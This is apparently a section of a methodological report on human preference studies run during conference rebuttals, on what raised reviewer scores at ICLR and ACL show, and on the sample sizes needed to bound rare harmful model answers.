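Results vary a lot when laboratories repeat these studies. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six studies. One repeat, of a study of summaries, produced almost exactly the original scores. In another, the system that originally came first for preserving a sentence's meaning fell from 90 points out of 100 to 46 and came last. The study most like a typical rebuttal study compared two summarizers on about 65 items. One laboratory confirmed the original winner and another found the opposite. This isn't surprising, because a win rate from 65 comparisons has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

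### The question, the raters and the prompts

Before collecting any judgments, authors should decide which models to compare, what to ask raters, how to count ties and when to stop. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions to settle in advance, taken from the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form for recording how researchers ran a human study. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) describes the current version, which researchers should ideally complete after the design is final and before the study starts. The paper acknowledges that this takes time, especially the first time, so authors are unlikely to start using the form during a rebuttal. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which only 13% of papers on text generation even stated their hypotheses.

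One advantage of a study added during review is that a reviewer may already have chosen the question it should answer. If the reviewer asked which answers people prefer and the authors reply that raters found theirs "more natural", the authors may have asked several questions and reported only the one that went well. Suppose raters answer five unrelated questions about each pair of answers and have no real preference on any of them. At the usual 5% significance level, each question has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result favoring the new method by chance, so the probability that at least one does is about 12%.

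The easiest raters to recruit quickly are the authors' colleagues, who may recognize the new method's style or want the paper to be accepted. Belz and Thomson's datasheet therefore includes questions about whether the authors already knew the raters and whether any of the raters were authors. Papers often don't make this clear. When Belz and colleagues asked about the "expert annotators" in some papers, the authors said these annotators were graduate students or colleagues. If a rebuttal mentions "three expert annotators" without explaining where they came from, reviewers should ask.

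Crowdworkers are more independent, but many rush. For *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to rate stories written by people and by GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards. Workers who saw only one kind of story rated GPT-2's about as highly as the human ones. Three English teachers also rated the two kinds separately, but scored GPT-2's clearly lower on everything except grammar. On average, about 42% of the crowdworkers' ratings came from people who typically spent under 40 seconds on a story. Amazon's records showed one worker spending six minutes per story, when the true median was 13 seconds. Requiring a good record on the site didn't solve the problem, and repeating the task on another day with new workers changed the scores enough to affect the comparison with GPT-2.

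The crowdworkers did much better when they saw both stories side by side, as raters do in most preference studies. Even so, authors should measure the median time per judgment themselves and report it, along with the number of raters they excluded. Raters in a hurry can now ask a chatbot which answer is better, so authors may unknowingly pay for an LLM's judgments instead of a person's.

Raters need practice too. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but most of the crowdworkers rated only one or two. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) recommends training crowdworkers with examples. Such training seems to be rare. Of the 28 experiments that Belz and colleagues examined in detail, none was known to include formal training and only one had a practice session.

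Authors should draw the prompts at random and say so. If they write only that they "selected 50 examples", they may have picked ones where their model did well. One way to check is to compare the new method's win rate under an LLM judge on those 50 prompts with its win rate on the whole test set. If it wins 70% on the prompts in the human study but 55% overall, the human result probably overstates its advantage. Authors rarely report both figures, but they can calculate them in minutes if they have already run the judge. Even a random sample of 50 prompts will usually miss rare harms.

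### Blinding, order and length

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and each model's answers should appear first about half the time. Authors who did this can say so in a sentence. *Style Over Substance* (2023) hid the models' names and made raters wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026), a study of speech transcripts, showed each pair in random order and didn't allow ties.

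If a rebuttal doesn't report the order in which raters saw the answers, the result could be an artifact of that order. Suppose raters have no preference between two methods but pick the answer on the left 55% of the time. A new method that is always on the left would then win 55% of comparisons, which many authors would report as an improvement. A statement that the order was random isn't quite enough, because Belz and colleagues found an experiment whose authors meant to randomize the order but did it wrongly. Reviewers can ask for the new method's win rate on each side, which would reveal both a bias toward one side and a failure to balance the order. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) recommends more testing and piloting to catch such mistakes before they affect results.

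Length is harder to deal with. Karpinska and colleagues cut all their stories to at most 150 words, but shortening a chatbot's answer could remove the part the user needed. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support conversations, gives judges a checklist reminding them to ignore length, formatting and position. Reminders are easy to add, but it's hard to know whether they work. I think authors should at least report the average length of each model's answers and the win rate among pairs of similar length. This takes a few minutes and no new raters, so authors have little excuse for leaving it out, especially if a reviewer asked for it.

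### How many judgments

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study of 100 people would find a significant difference over 80% of the time, but a study of 25 would do so only about 30% of the time.

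Suppose authors want an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of $p$, using a test against 50% at the 5% level. The number of independent comparisons they need is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a win rate of 55%, the numerator is about 1.40 and the denominator is 0.05, so $n$ is about 780. A win rate of 60% takes about 195 comparisons, and 53% takes about 2,200. With 100 comparisons, authors can reliably detect only a win rate of about 64% or more.

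Small studies can mislead even when they find a real difference. If the true win rate is 55%, a study with 100 comparisons needs at least 61 wins for a significant result. This happens about 13% of the time, and the reported win rate is then at least 11 points above even instead of the true 5. Card and colleagues warn that significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate differences and sometimes get the direction wrong.

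These numbers assume that every comparison is independent, but judgments from the same person aren't. Someone who likes detailed answers will keep choosing the more detailed model. If each rater gives $m$ judgments and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the authors need to multiply the sample size by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 50 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$, which raises 780 comparisons to about 2,700. Even a correlation this small means that individual raters' win rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The correlation varies between tasks, and authors rarely report enough to estimate it.

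The table shows what it takes to detect a 55% win rate with this correlation, if each judgment takes three minutes.

| Judgments per rater | Raters | Total judgments | Hours of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 | 39 |
| 10 | 113 | 1,130 | 57 |
| 20 | 76 | 1,520 | 76 |
| 50 | 54 | 2,700 | 135 |

Having the same raters judge more pairs soon adds little. At this correlation, one rater's judgments can never provide more information than 20 independent comparisons, however many pairs they judge. Detecting a 55% win rate therefore takes at least 39 raters. Three raters, the most common number in Mei and colleagues' audit, provide at most the equivalent of 60 independent comparisons, enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 68%.

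Authors should therefore report the number of raters as well as the number of judgments, and limit how many judgments each rater can make. Without a limit, a few people may do most of the work. In Karpinska and colleagues' experiments, a handful of workers supplied over half the ratings. *Style Over Substance* allowed each rater at most 20 judgments and used 377 raters. Studies rarely calculate in advance how many raters they need, but *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) did, and found that it needed at least 15 per item for 90% power.

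The largest study in the table is feasible during a rebuttal. It takes 135 hours of rating, or two and a half hours for each of the 54 raters. At $14 an hour, the minimum Karpinska and colleagues aimed to pay crowdworkers, the wages would be about $1,900. Authors with a rating website ready could collect these judgments well within two weeks, and perhaps within NeurIPS's five days.

Preparation is harder to speed up. Besides getting ethics approval, authors need to pilot the task and train the raters. Mei and colleagues trained their own team for three weeks, though coding research papers is harder than comparing two answers. Karpinska and colleagues hired teachers through a freelancing site and took about a week to collect 400 ratings from each. If authors report thousands of judgments but no pilot, their results may be very precise even though the question confused the raters.

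### Agreement, analysis and data

To measure agreement, authors need at least two people to judge some of the same pairs. Authors in a hurry may collect only one judgment per pair to cover more prompts, which is sensible but leaves agreement unknown. Having a second person judge about 100 of the pairs would be a reasonable compromise. In Mei and colleagues' audit, only about half the papers with more than one rater reported agreement.

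A phrase like "high agreement" means little without a number, and even a percentage can mislead. If raters pick the new method 80% of the time regardless of what the answers say, two of them will agree on 68% of pairs by chance. Low agreement may mean that raters have different tastes or that the instructions are unclear. Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers re-rate 60 of the stories they had disagreed on most. In about 20% of cases, one of the teachers disagreed with their own earlier rating, which they attributed to a lapse of judgment. The teachers then discussed the remaining disagreements and reached consensus on 80% of the stories. Discussion helps catch mistakes, but authors shouldn't report the resulting consensus as agreement between independent raters.

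A tiny p-value based on hundreds of judgments from a handful of people suggests that the analysis wrongly treated all the judgments as independent. In the DPO paper's human study, for example, only about 11 people compared DPO with PPO. If judgments by the same rater had a correlation of 0.05, that alone would widen the confidence interval for DPO's win rate from the earlier estimate of 51% to 65% to about 49% to 67%, which includes 50%, or no preference. Card and colleagues recommend mixed-effects models, which account for differences between raters and between items. A simpler option is to calculate the win rate for each rater and see how much it varies.

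Authors also need to explain whom they excluded and when they stopped collecting judgments. Belz and colleagues found flaws including attention checks that only some participants had to take. Participants who failed couldn't continue, but the researchers kept the work they had already done. The decision to stop is a particular problem during a rebuttal, when authors are likely to watch the results come in. If they test the result at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as it is significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Reviewers should ask authors to explain an odd total such as 137 judgments, though the reason may be innocent.

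Readers could check most of these things themselves if authors released the instructions and the individual judgments. Each judgment needs an anonymous rater code, the prompt, the order of the answers, the choice and the time taken. In a NeurIPS reply, authors may only be able to promise the data, but they can still describe the study properly. Mei and colleagues, for example, summarize their own study in about 160 words, which would easily fit in an ICML reply. Such summaries can easily contain errors, though. Theirs gives agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, while their methods section gives 81%.

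Asking for the data during the review is worthwhile because the authors still have it then. Many authors who replied to Belz and colleagues couldn't supply what the team needed, most often because they had left their position, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files.

### Results that authors don't report

Authors who start a human study to save their paper have a strong incentive to report it only if it helps. If the result is disappointing, they can say they didn't have time to run a study, and reviewers can't tell whether that is true.

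Suppose 100 teams have methods that people like no better than the baseline. Each team collects 100 independent comparisons and reports the study only if its method wins at least 55%. About 18 teams will report a study, with an average win rate of about 57%, and reviewers won't hear about the other 82. Larger studies are much less likely to reach 55% by luck; with 780 comparisons, fewer than one team in 300 would.

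Card and colleagues looked for signs of selective reporting in human studies from a 2019 conference. Smaller studies tended to report slightly larger improvements, as they would if authors dropped disappointing results, but the trend was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Selective reporting may be worse in rebuttals, where authors have more to lose from a bad result and can leave it out without changing the paper. This would be hard to measure, because a study that authors never mention does not appear in the open review record.

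Reviewers can ask whether the authors ran any other human comparisons and whether they chose the number of judgments in advance. Authors could lie, but that is a much bigger step than staying quiet. The best evidence is a public comment, posted before the results were in, where the authors state how many raters and judgments they plan to collect. If they never report back, reviewers know to ask what happened.

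### What a small study can still show

Small studies are still useful, because large errors can be found with few judgments. Suppose an LLM judge gives a new method a 70% win rate, but people prefer its answer in only 16 of 40 randomly chosen pairs. Assuming independent judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the human win rate is about 26% to 55%, so the judge is almost certainly overrating the method. Forty comparisons take about two hours of rating. A check this small would also have exposed the null models that scored well on AlpacaEval.

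A favorable result from the same check would show much less. If people preferred the new method in 26 of the 40 pairs, the interval would be about 50% to 78%. That is good evidence that the judge isn't badly wrong, but people might still have almost no preference between the methods. A favorable result is weaker still because authors may report such results selectively. Authors who volunteer an unfavorable result probably haven't picked it to help their case.

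Reviewers' requests should therefore depend on the claim. If they suspect that an LLM judge has badly overrated a method, they can request 40 comparisons on the first day of the discussion and reasonably expect an answer within a few days. Supporting a claimed 55% win rate with people takes at least 780 comparisons.

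## What a raised score after rebuttal shows

Suppose a reviewer asks for a study, the authors run 780 comparisons during the rebuttal and report a 55% win rate, and the reviewer raises the score from 5 to 6. The higher score might be the reviewer's verdict on the study, and someone reading the open review record may take it that way. But reviewers also raise scores for other reasons, most of which add nothing to the evidence that people prefer the method.

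| Reason for the raise | Example | Evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The authors report a human study that the paper lacked. | Stronger, if the study is good |
| A corrected misreading | The reviewer learns that the comparison was in the appendix all along. | Unchanged, though the reviewer now judges it properly |
| Conformity | The other reviewers all gave an 8, and the reviewer doesn't want to be the outlier. | Unchanged |
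| Courtesy | The authors were polite and worked hard, and the reviewer wants to reward them. | Unchanged |

The two reviewers who raised their scores for the 2020 summarization paper, one from 6 to 7 and the other from 2 to 6, both seem to have corrected a misreading. Most score increases are harder to classify, and a reviewer may have several reasons. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns across thousands of reviews.

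### How often scores rise

Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, studied reviews from ACL 2018, a large computational linguistics conference. (This is a different Gao from the one who measured over-optimization.) They had scores from before and after the rebuttal for both accepted and rejected papers. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?*, collected similar data for ICLR 2022 by copying the reviews the day after their release and again four months later. Kargaran and colleagues did this for ICLR 2024 and 2025.

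| Conference | Scores compared | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 6% | 6% |
| ICLR 2022 | 12,863 | 18% | 1% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 17% | 1% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 23% | 1% |

Most reviewers don't change their scores. At ICLR, those who do nearly always raise them, while at ACL as many reviewers lowered their scores as raised them. Huang and colleagues suspect that ICLR reviewers feel more pressure because their reviews are public. Another possible reason is that ACL asked authors to point out factual errors, whereas ICLR invites new results. The conferences differ in too many ways to tell what explains the gap.

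Reviewers most often raise scores near the borderline, where raises matter most. The most common changes at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 were from 5 to 6, 6 to 8 and 3 to 5. Kargaran and colleagues ranked papers by average score and found that nearly 20% of those in the top 30% before the rebuttal fell out of it afterwards. ICLR accepted about 30% of papers in those years, so score changes could have affected roughly one in five acceptances. It accepted over half the papers whose average rose, but only about one in ten of those whose average stayed the same.

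The raises may not have caused the acceptances. *Rebutting Rebuttals*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, reanalyzed the ACL scores and objected that reviewers often change a score to match the decision they expect. Reviewers changed about 8% of scores on papers whose authors never replied, compared with 13% overall. The article concluded that about half of all changes had causes other than the rebuttal.

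It then counted how many rebuttals were clearly effective. A rebuttal qualified if ACL accepted the paper, the average score rose, and at least one reviewer's score moved further from the initial average. Only 24 rebuttals qualified, or 1.6% of submissions. At CHI 2020, a conference on human-computer interaction, the same method suggested that rebuttals and the discussions after them had saved about 3.7% of submissions from rejection. I think this test is too strict, because a harsh reviewer who joins the others after seeing a good experiment is counted as conforming. The figures are better read as a rough minimum.

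Some score increases at ICLR almost certainly had nothing to do with a rebuttal. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers changed many scores, mostly upward, within an hour of the reviews' release. Authors would barely have had time to read the reviews, let alone run an experiment, but reviewers could already see each other's reviews.

### What predicts a raise

Gao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score. They measured its success with macro-F1, which gives the three outcomes equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Always predicting "keep" scored 0.30. The model scored 0.34 using only the authors' reply, 0.53 using only the reviewers' initial scores, and 0.54 using both. The gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the other reviewers' scores was by far the most important factor.

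The reply mattered more for borderline papers, whose scores rose more often when it specifically addressed the reviewer's points. However, the model's training data included only 80 raised scores, and only 31% of authors had agreed to share their replies.

Later studies report AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen review whose score rose a higher chance of rising than a randomly chosen review whose score didn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Huang and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.770 from the reviewers' initial scores alone. Adding the text of the reviews and replies, the authors' rebuttal strategies and facts about the paper raised it only to 0.774.

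In *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026) studied 73,000 reviewers' scores from ICLR 2024 and 2025, using language models to sort what authors and reviewers wrote into 44 features. In a subset of 6,705 cases with a real discussion, the initial reviews alone gave an AUC of 0.747, and adding the discussion raised it to 0.804. Out of 1,000 random pairs, the model would therefore order about 747 correctly without the discussion and 804 with it.

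The better result is probably due in part to better measurement. Huang and colleagues counted words and polite phrases, which reveal little about whether a reply answered the objection. But a discussion also includes the reviewer's comments, and if a reviewer writes that the new results resolve the main concern, the text nearly states the outcome the model is supposed to predict. An AUC of 0.747 measures only how well the model ranks reviews, so it doesn't show that the initial reviews cause three quarters of raises.

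Louis and colleagues also had a language model guess each score from the text of the review. Scores later rose 31.9% of the time when the text sounded more positive than the actual score, and 8.3% of the time when it sounded more negative. Some reviewers may therefore have been willing to give a higher score before they read the rebuttal.

The most reliable signals in the discussions mostly described rebuttals that failed. Kargaran and colleagues found something similar when they had GPT-4o label the strategies in a sample of 4,000 papers. Reviewers raised their scores less often after vague defenses and more often after clarifications backed by evidence. But in their model, evidence-backed clarification had a weight of only 0.23, close to the 0.19 for agreeing or disagreeing without evidence. The other reviewers' average score had a weight of 0.55, and the reviewer's own initial score had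 a weight of −1.01.

Evidence-backed clarification also covers much more than new experiments. At ACL, the replies that preceded score increases tended to cite specific lines and tables in the original paper, which suggests that many of them corrected misreadings. New experiments probably matter more at ICLR, where weak or missing baselines were among the most common complaints and authors had time to add new ones.

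The evidence that politeness raises scores is weaker. At ICLR 2022, reviewers raised 34% of scores after the politest third of replies and 14% after the least polite third. But Huang and colleagues ranked replies by the number of polite phrases, which may partly reflect length. At ACL, impolite replies were associated with lower scores, but extra politeness didn't seem to raise the scores of borderline papers.

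### Conformity or correction?

The importance of the other reviewers' scores is weaker evidence of conformity than it seems, because those scores would also matter if reviewers were correcting mistakes. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 8 and the fourth gives it 3. The fourth is the most likely to have missed something, so a good reply will often raise that score, even if the reviewer doesn't care what the others think.

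Experiments are better at separating the two. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which researchers showed reviewers scores from colleagues who didn't exist. Forty-seven percent of the reviewers changed their own scores, although they had learned nothing new about the work. This can be reasonable, because other experts' opinions are evidence about quality. But if one reviewer finds a human study convincing and the other two follow, the three raised scores reflect only one independent judgment of the study.

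*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) tested a narrower kind of influence at ICML 2020 by varying which reviewer opened the discussion. According to Liu and colleagues, the trial found no evidence that the other reviewers followed the one who spoke first. Reviewers could see each other's scores regardless of who opened the discussion, so those scores could still have influenced them.

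### Why 23% and 30% are both right

Kargaran and colleagues found that 23% of ICLR 2025 scores rose, whereas Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, put the figure at 30%. Both used the same archive, but Kargaran and colleagues included withdrawn papers, while Arbuzov and colleagues counted only papers that stayed in until the decision.

In the published counts, reviewers raised 10,728 scores, of which 10,348 were on papers that received a decision. The other papers had roughly 11,700 scores, and reviewers raised only about 380 of them, or about 3%. Authors who withdraw after bad reviews usually have little reason to argue, and reviewers have little reason to reconsider.

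For a paper whose authors stayed to the end, 30% is the better comparison. But these papers are a selected group, so it would be wrong to tell every author that they have a 30% chance of raising each score.

### More agreement, but a worse list

Arbuzov and colleagues also asked whether the changes helped ICLR choose better papers. Among the 2025 papers that received a decision, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 before the rebuttal to 0.33 after it. Nearly all of this gain came from papers ICLR later accepted, whose scores rose and moved further from those of the rejected papers.

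A common case is a paper with a single low score, at least two points below all the others. In 2025, reviewers raised that score about half the time. ICLR accepted 53% of these papers when the low score rose and 19% when it didn't. The data don't show whether the raise helped the paper get in or the reviewer raised the score because acceptance already looked likely.

To find out what such changes would do on their own, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference:

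1. Each paper has a hidden quality, and each review reports that quality plus a random error.
2. The authors set the size of the errors and the cutoffs between scores to match the real first-round scores.
3. Each simulated score then changes the way a real one did, drawn at random from real reviews with the same initial score and a similar distance from the other reviewers' average.
4. The conference accepts the top 32% of papers by average score, before and after the changes.

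The simulated reviewers raised scores as often as the real ones but learned nothing new about the papers. Their agreement still rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three fifths of the increase among real reviewers. The share of accepted papers that were truly in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%, because only about a third of the newly accepted papers were in that top group, compared with half of those they replaced. The results for 2024 were similar, with the share falling from 62.8% to 59.6%.

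The simulation was almost bound to make selection worse, because score changes that contain no information about quality mostly add noise. So it is a poor guide to whether real rebuttals are harmful. It is more useful as a warning that reviewers can come to agree much more without knowing any more about the paper.

The remaining two fifths of the gain could come from real evidence. A good human study might convince several reviewers of the same paper, which the simulation leaves out because it changes each score separately. But those reviewers might also have been following one another or the area chair. The simulation also doesn't account for whether the authors replied. Arbuzov and colleagues cite Louis and colleagues' finding that scores rose 27.0% of the time after a reply and 2.7% of the time without one. That gap probably exaggerates the effect of replying, since authors whose reviews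 leave no hope of acceptance often don't reply.

The model also assumes that quality and errors both follow a normal distribution and that every paper and reviewer is equally noisy. "Quality" here means whatever reviewers' judgments have in common, including their shared mistakes. If all of them trust an LLM judge that favors long answers, a paper whose method produces long answers will count as better. The model leaves out what the authors wrote, whether their new results were sound, and how the area chair weighed them.

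### Two committees for the same paper

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes a more direct test at NeurIPS 2021, where two independent committees each reviewed the same 10% of submissions. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of those papers. The NeurIPS organizers estimated that a second committee would have rejected 50.6% of the papers the first accepted and accepted 14.9% of those the first rejected.

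Each committee had its own rebuttal and discussion. If reviewers had learned a lot about the papers from these, the two committees' scores should have become more alike. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the correlation between the committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before the discussion to 0.586 after.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this NeurIPS result. Some authors put more work into their replies to the committee that seemed more likely to accept, which would have pushed the two sets of scores apart. And if most reviewers kept their scores, even excellent changes by the rest could have affected the correlation only slightly. At NeurIPS in 2016, for example, under 10% of reviews changed score. Research on grant proposals is consistent with the result, however. In one experiment that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, agreement after discussion rose within each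 panel but fell between panels.

When all the reviewers of a paper end up at 8, their scores are not three or four independent confirmations of the claim. Their first-round scores are better evidence of what each reviewer thought, but they don't reflect any human study added later.

### When the score doesn't move

A reviewer might also give late evidence too little weight. Authors often suspect reviewers of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate. If they are right, a human study in the rebuttal would count for less than the same study in the original paper.

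Liu and colleagues tested this with 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, who each reviewed the same fake paper. Half saw an animated graph in which the paper's method improved a rating by about 0.4 on a 5-point scale. The other half saw the graph frozen on its first frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02. After this second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the working graph and let them revise their scores. Because the fault was technical, reviewers had no reason to punish the authors for it.

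| Average score | Overall (1–10) | Evaluation (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen graph, before the correction | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| Frozen graph, after the correction | 5.91 | 2.39 |
| Working graph from the start | 6.04 | 2.35 |

After the correction, the two groups' scores no longer differed significantly, so the trial found no evidence of anchoring, but it couldn't rule out a modest effect. Scores varied more than the researchers had expected, and even the initial half-point gap in overall scores was only borderline significant. An anchoring effect that preserved only part of that gap would have been even harder to detect. The trial also left out the other reviewers, the area chair and any argument with the authors, all of which might make a real reviewer more stubborn.

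Although the paper's main result had become about twenty times larger, only 15 of the 54 reviewers who saw the correction raised their overall score. The other 39 kept theirs, though some of them raised their score for the paper's evaluation. An unchanged overall score therefore doesn't show that a reviewer found a late human study unconvincing.

Category scores may also help identify raises that had little to do with evidence. In the trial, where the evidence had improved, 14 of the 15 reviewers who raised their overall score also changed a category score. Kargaran and colleagues found that only 28% of ICLR 2025 reviewers who raised their overall score changed any other score, and only 12% changed the soundness score. Many of the ICLR reviewers may not have bothered to update the rest of the form, whereas trial participants were asked to do this. Still, if a reviewer also raises the soundness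 score after seeing a human study, the study is more likely to be the reason for the higher overall score.

### What one point can do at ICLR 2027

A single raise now matters a great deal. By November 6, 2026, the 40,458 papers with public scores at ICLR 2027 had received 125,048 reviews. At three hours each, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate, these took 188 working years. They also estimated how noisy the first-round reviews were in each of the last five years, and simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers on those scores:

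| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviews | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

The correlations are calculated from the model's underlying scores and include withdrawn papers where the records allow. The earlier figure of 0.15 for 2025 is lower because it uses the rounded scores reviewers entered and leaves out withdrawn papers, many of which reviewers agreed were weak.

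The correlation is $1/(1+v)$, where $v$ is the variance of reviewers' errors divided by the variance in quality between papers. Arbuzov and colleagues call $v$ the noise, and estimate that it rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027. The increase by 2025 came from papers becoming harder to tell apart, with fewer scores of 8 and more papers near the cutoff. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more in 2025 than in 2023.

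Final scores don't show this trend. *The Review Lottery* (2026) fits a similar model to ICLR's final scores from 2017 to 2025 and, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, finds no significant change in noise. Two committees simulated with that model also disagree about as often as the two real committees did at NeurIPS 2021. Measuring how well reviewers agreed before they influenced each other requires the first-round scores.

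The share of accepted papers that belong fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027, mostly because the review process changed. ICLR moved to a four-level scale, and the average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1. Extra noise explains only 0.7 points of the drop. However, the 2027 figures come from early in the discussion, and late reviews could improve them.

With three reviews on a four-level scale, many papers tie. In the simulation, the cutoff falls at an average of 2.33, such as two 2s and a 3. About 17% of papers score higher. Another 21% have exactly that average, and the conference has room for about 70% of them. Suppose a paper has three 2s, which puts it below the cutoff. If one reviewer raises a 2 to a 3 and other papers' scores stay the same, its chance of acceptance rises from zero to about 70%. A second such raise makes acceptance certain. Real area chairs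 don't follow scores this mechanically, but one reviewer's generosity could easily decide whether a paper about preferences is accepted.

### How to study human-feedback papers

None of these studies separately examines papers on human-feedback methods, or rebuttals that added a human study. Reviewers do ask for human studies. Gao and colleagues read about 300 criticisms from ACL 2018 and found that 28% concerned evaluation and analysis, including missing human evaluations. But it isn't known how often authors respond by adding a human evaluation, or how much it helps.

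The ICLR 2024 and 2025 data would allow a first attempt, because they include rejected papers, public replies and nearly all the first-round scores. ICLR 2026 is much less useful because the organizers rolled back the scores. The study could work like this:

1. Find the papers that claim to capture human preferences better, including withdrawn ones, by reading abstracts instead of relying on keywords alone.
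2. Mark every first-round review that asks for human evaluation.
3. Have two people read the authors' replies without seeing any later scores or comments from reviewers. They record whether the authors added a human study, added a different experiment, only explained something, or didn't reply.
4. For each human study, record the number of raters and judgments, the win rate, and whether the raters knew which model wrote which answer.
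5. Compare how often scores rose after each kind of reply, among reviews with similar initial scores and a similar distance from the other reviewers.

The researchers would have to avoid mixing up versions of the same review. When Lu tested how well language models could predict scores from the text of reviews, pairing the original text with scores from after the rebuttal made the models look better than they were and changed which one ranked first.

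The most informative comparison would be between reviewers of the same paper. Suppose one reviewer asked for a human study, another didn't, and both started at 5. Both can read the new results and see the other reviewers' scores. If reviewers who asked for the study are much more likely to raise their scores, the study probably mattered. Courtesy could still explain some of the difference, since people may feel obliged to reward authors who did what they asked. An analyst could estimate how much by looking at reviewers who asked for something else, such as another baseline, and got it.

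Conferences should also check whether better studies lead to more raised scores. If reviewers raise scores as often after 40 comparisons by the authors' colleagues as after 800 by independent raters, they are rewarding authors for running a study at all, regardless of what it shows.

Two years of data may not be enough. Suppose 400 papers qualify, with four reviews each, and one review in ten asks for a human study. That gives 160 requests. Suppose also that authors meet half of these requests, and that 25% of scores rise when a request isn't met. The researchers could then reliably detect an effect only if about 46% or more of scores rose when a request was met. The much larger pool from ICLR 2027 would help once its discussion is over, provided someone has saved the first-round scores.

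Even if scores rose much more often after a human study than after a plain explanation, that wouldn't prove that human studies persuade reviewers. Authors are more likely to run a study when a reviewer seems open to persuasion, and more likely to report it when it goes well. But if scores rose no more often after a human study, it would be hard to argue that raised scores show that reviewers found the new evidence convincing.

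## The standard for safety-relevant claims

A claim is safety-relevant if people may rely on it when deciding whether a model or training method is safe to use, even if the word "safe" doesn't appear in the paper. For example, if an abstract reports that a method captures human preferences better, a company choosing how to train a medical chatbot may take that as a reason to trust the method. But even a large, well-run study of which answers people prefer wouldn't show whether a model is safe.

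A preference win gives the company little evidence that its chatbot is safe. Seriously harmful responses are rare, so raters may never see one. If they do, they may not recognize the harm, and may even prefer that response. Users will also ask different questions than raters do and have more at stake in the answers.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in every thousand. Raters in a study of 780 comparisons would have a 46% chance of never seeing such an answer. Yet a product that answers ten million prompts a day would give 10,000 dangerous answers daily.

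It makes more sense to count dangerous answers directly. Suppose the authors run $n$ independent trials, each with a prompt drawn at random from those that users send, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

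If no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so ruling out 0.1% takes about 4,700 trials.

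A claim that one method is safer than another needs a large sample when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose the old method gives a dangerous answer 0.2% of the time and the new one 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, authors would need about 23,500 answers from each model. A paper that tests 500 prompts can't show that its method halved a rate this low.

The trials also have to be independent. If authors write 30 prompts and reword each one ten times, their 300 answers may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would not rule out a failure rate of about 10%.

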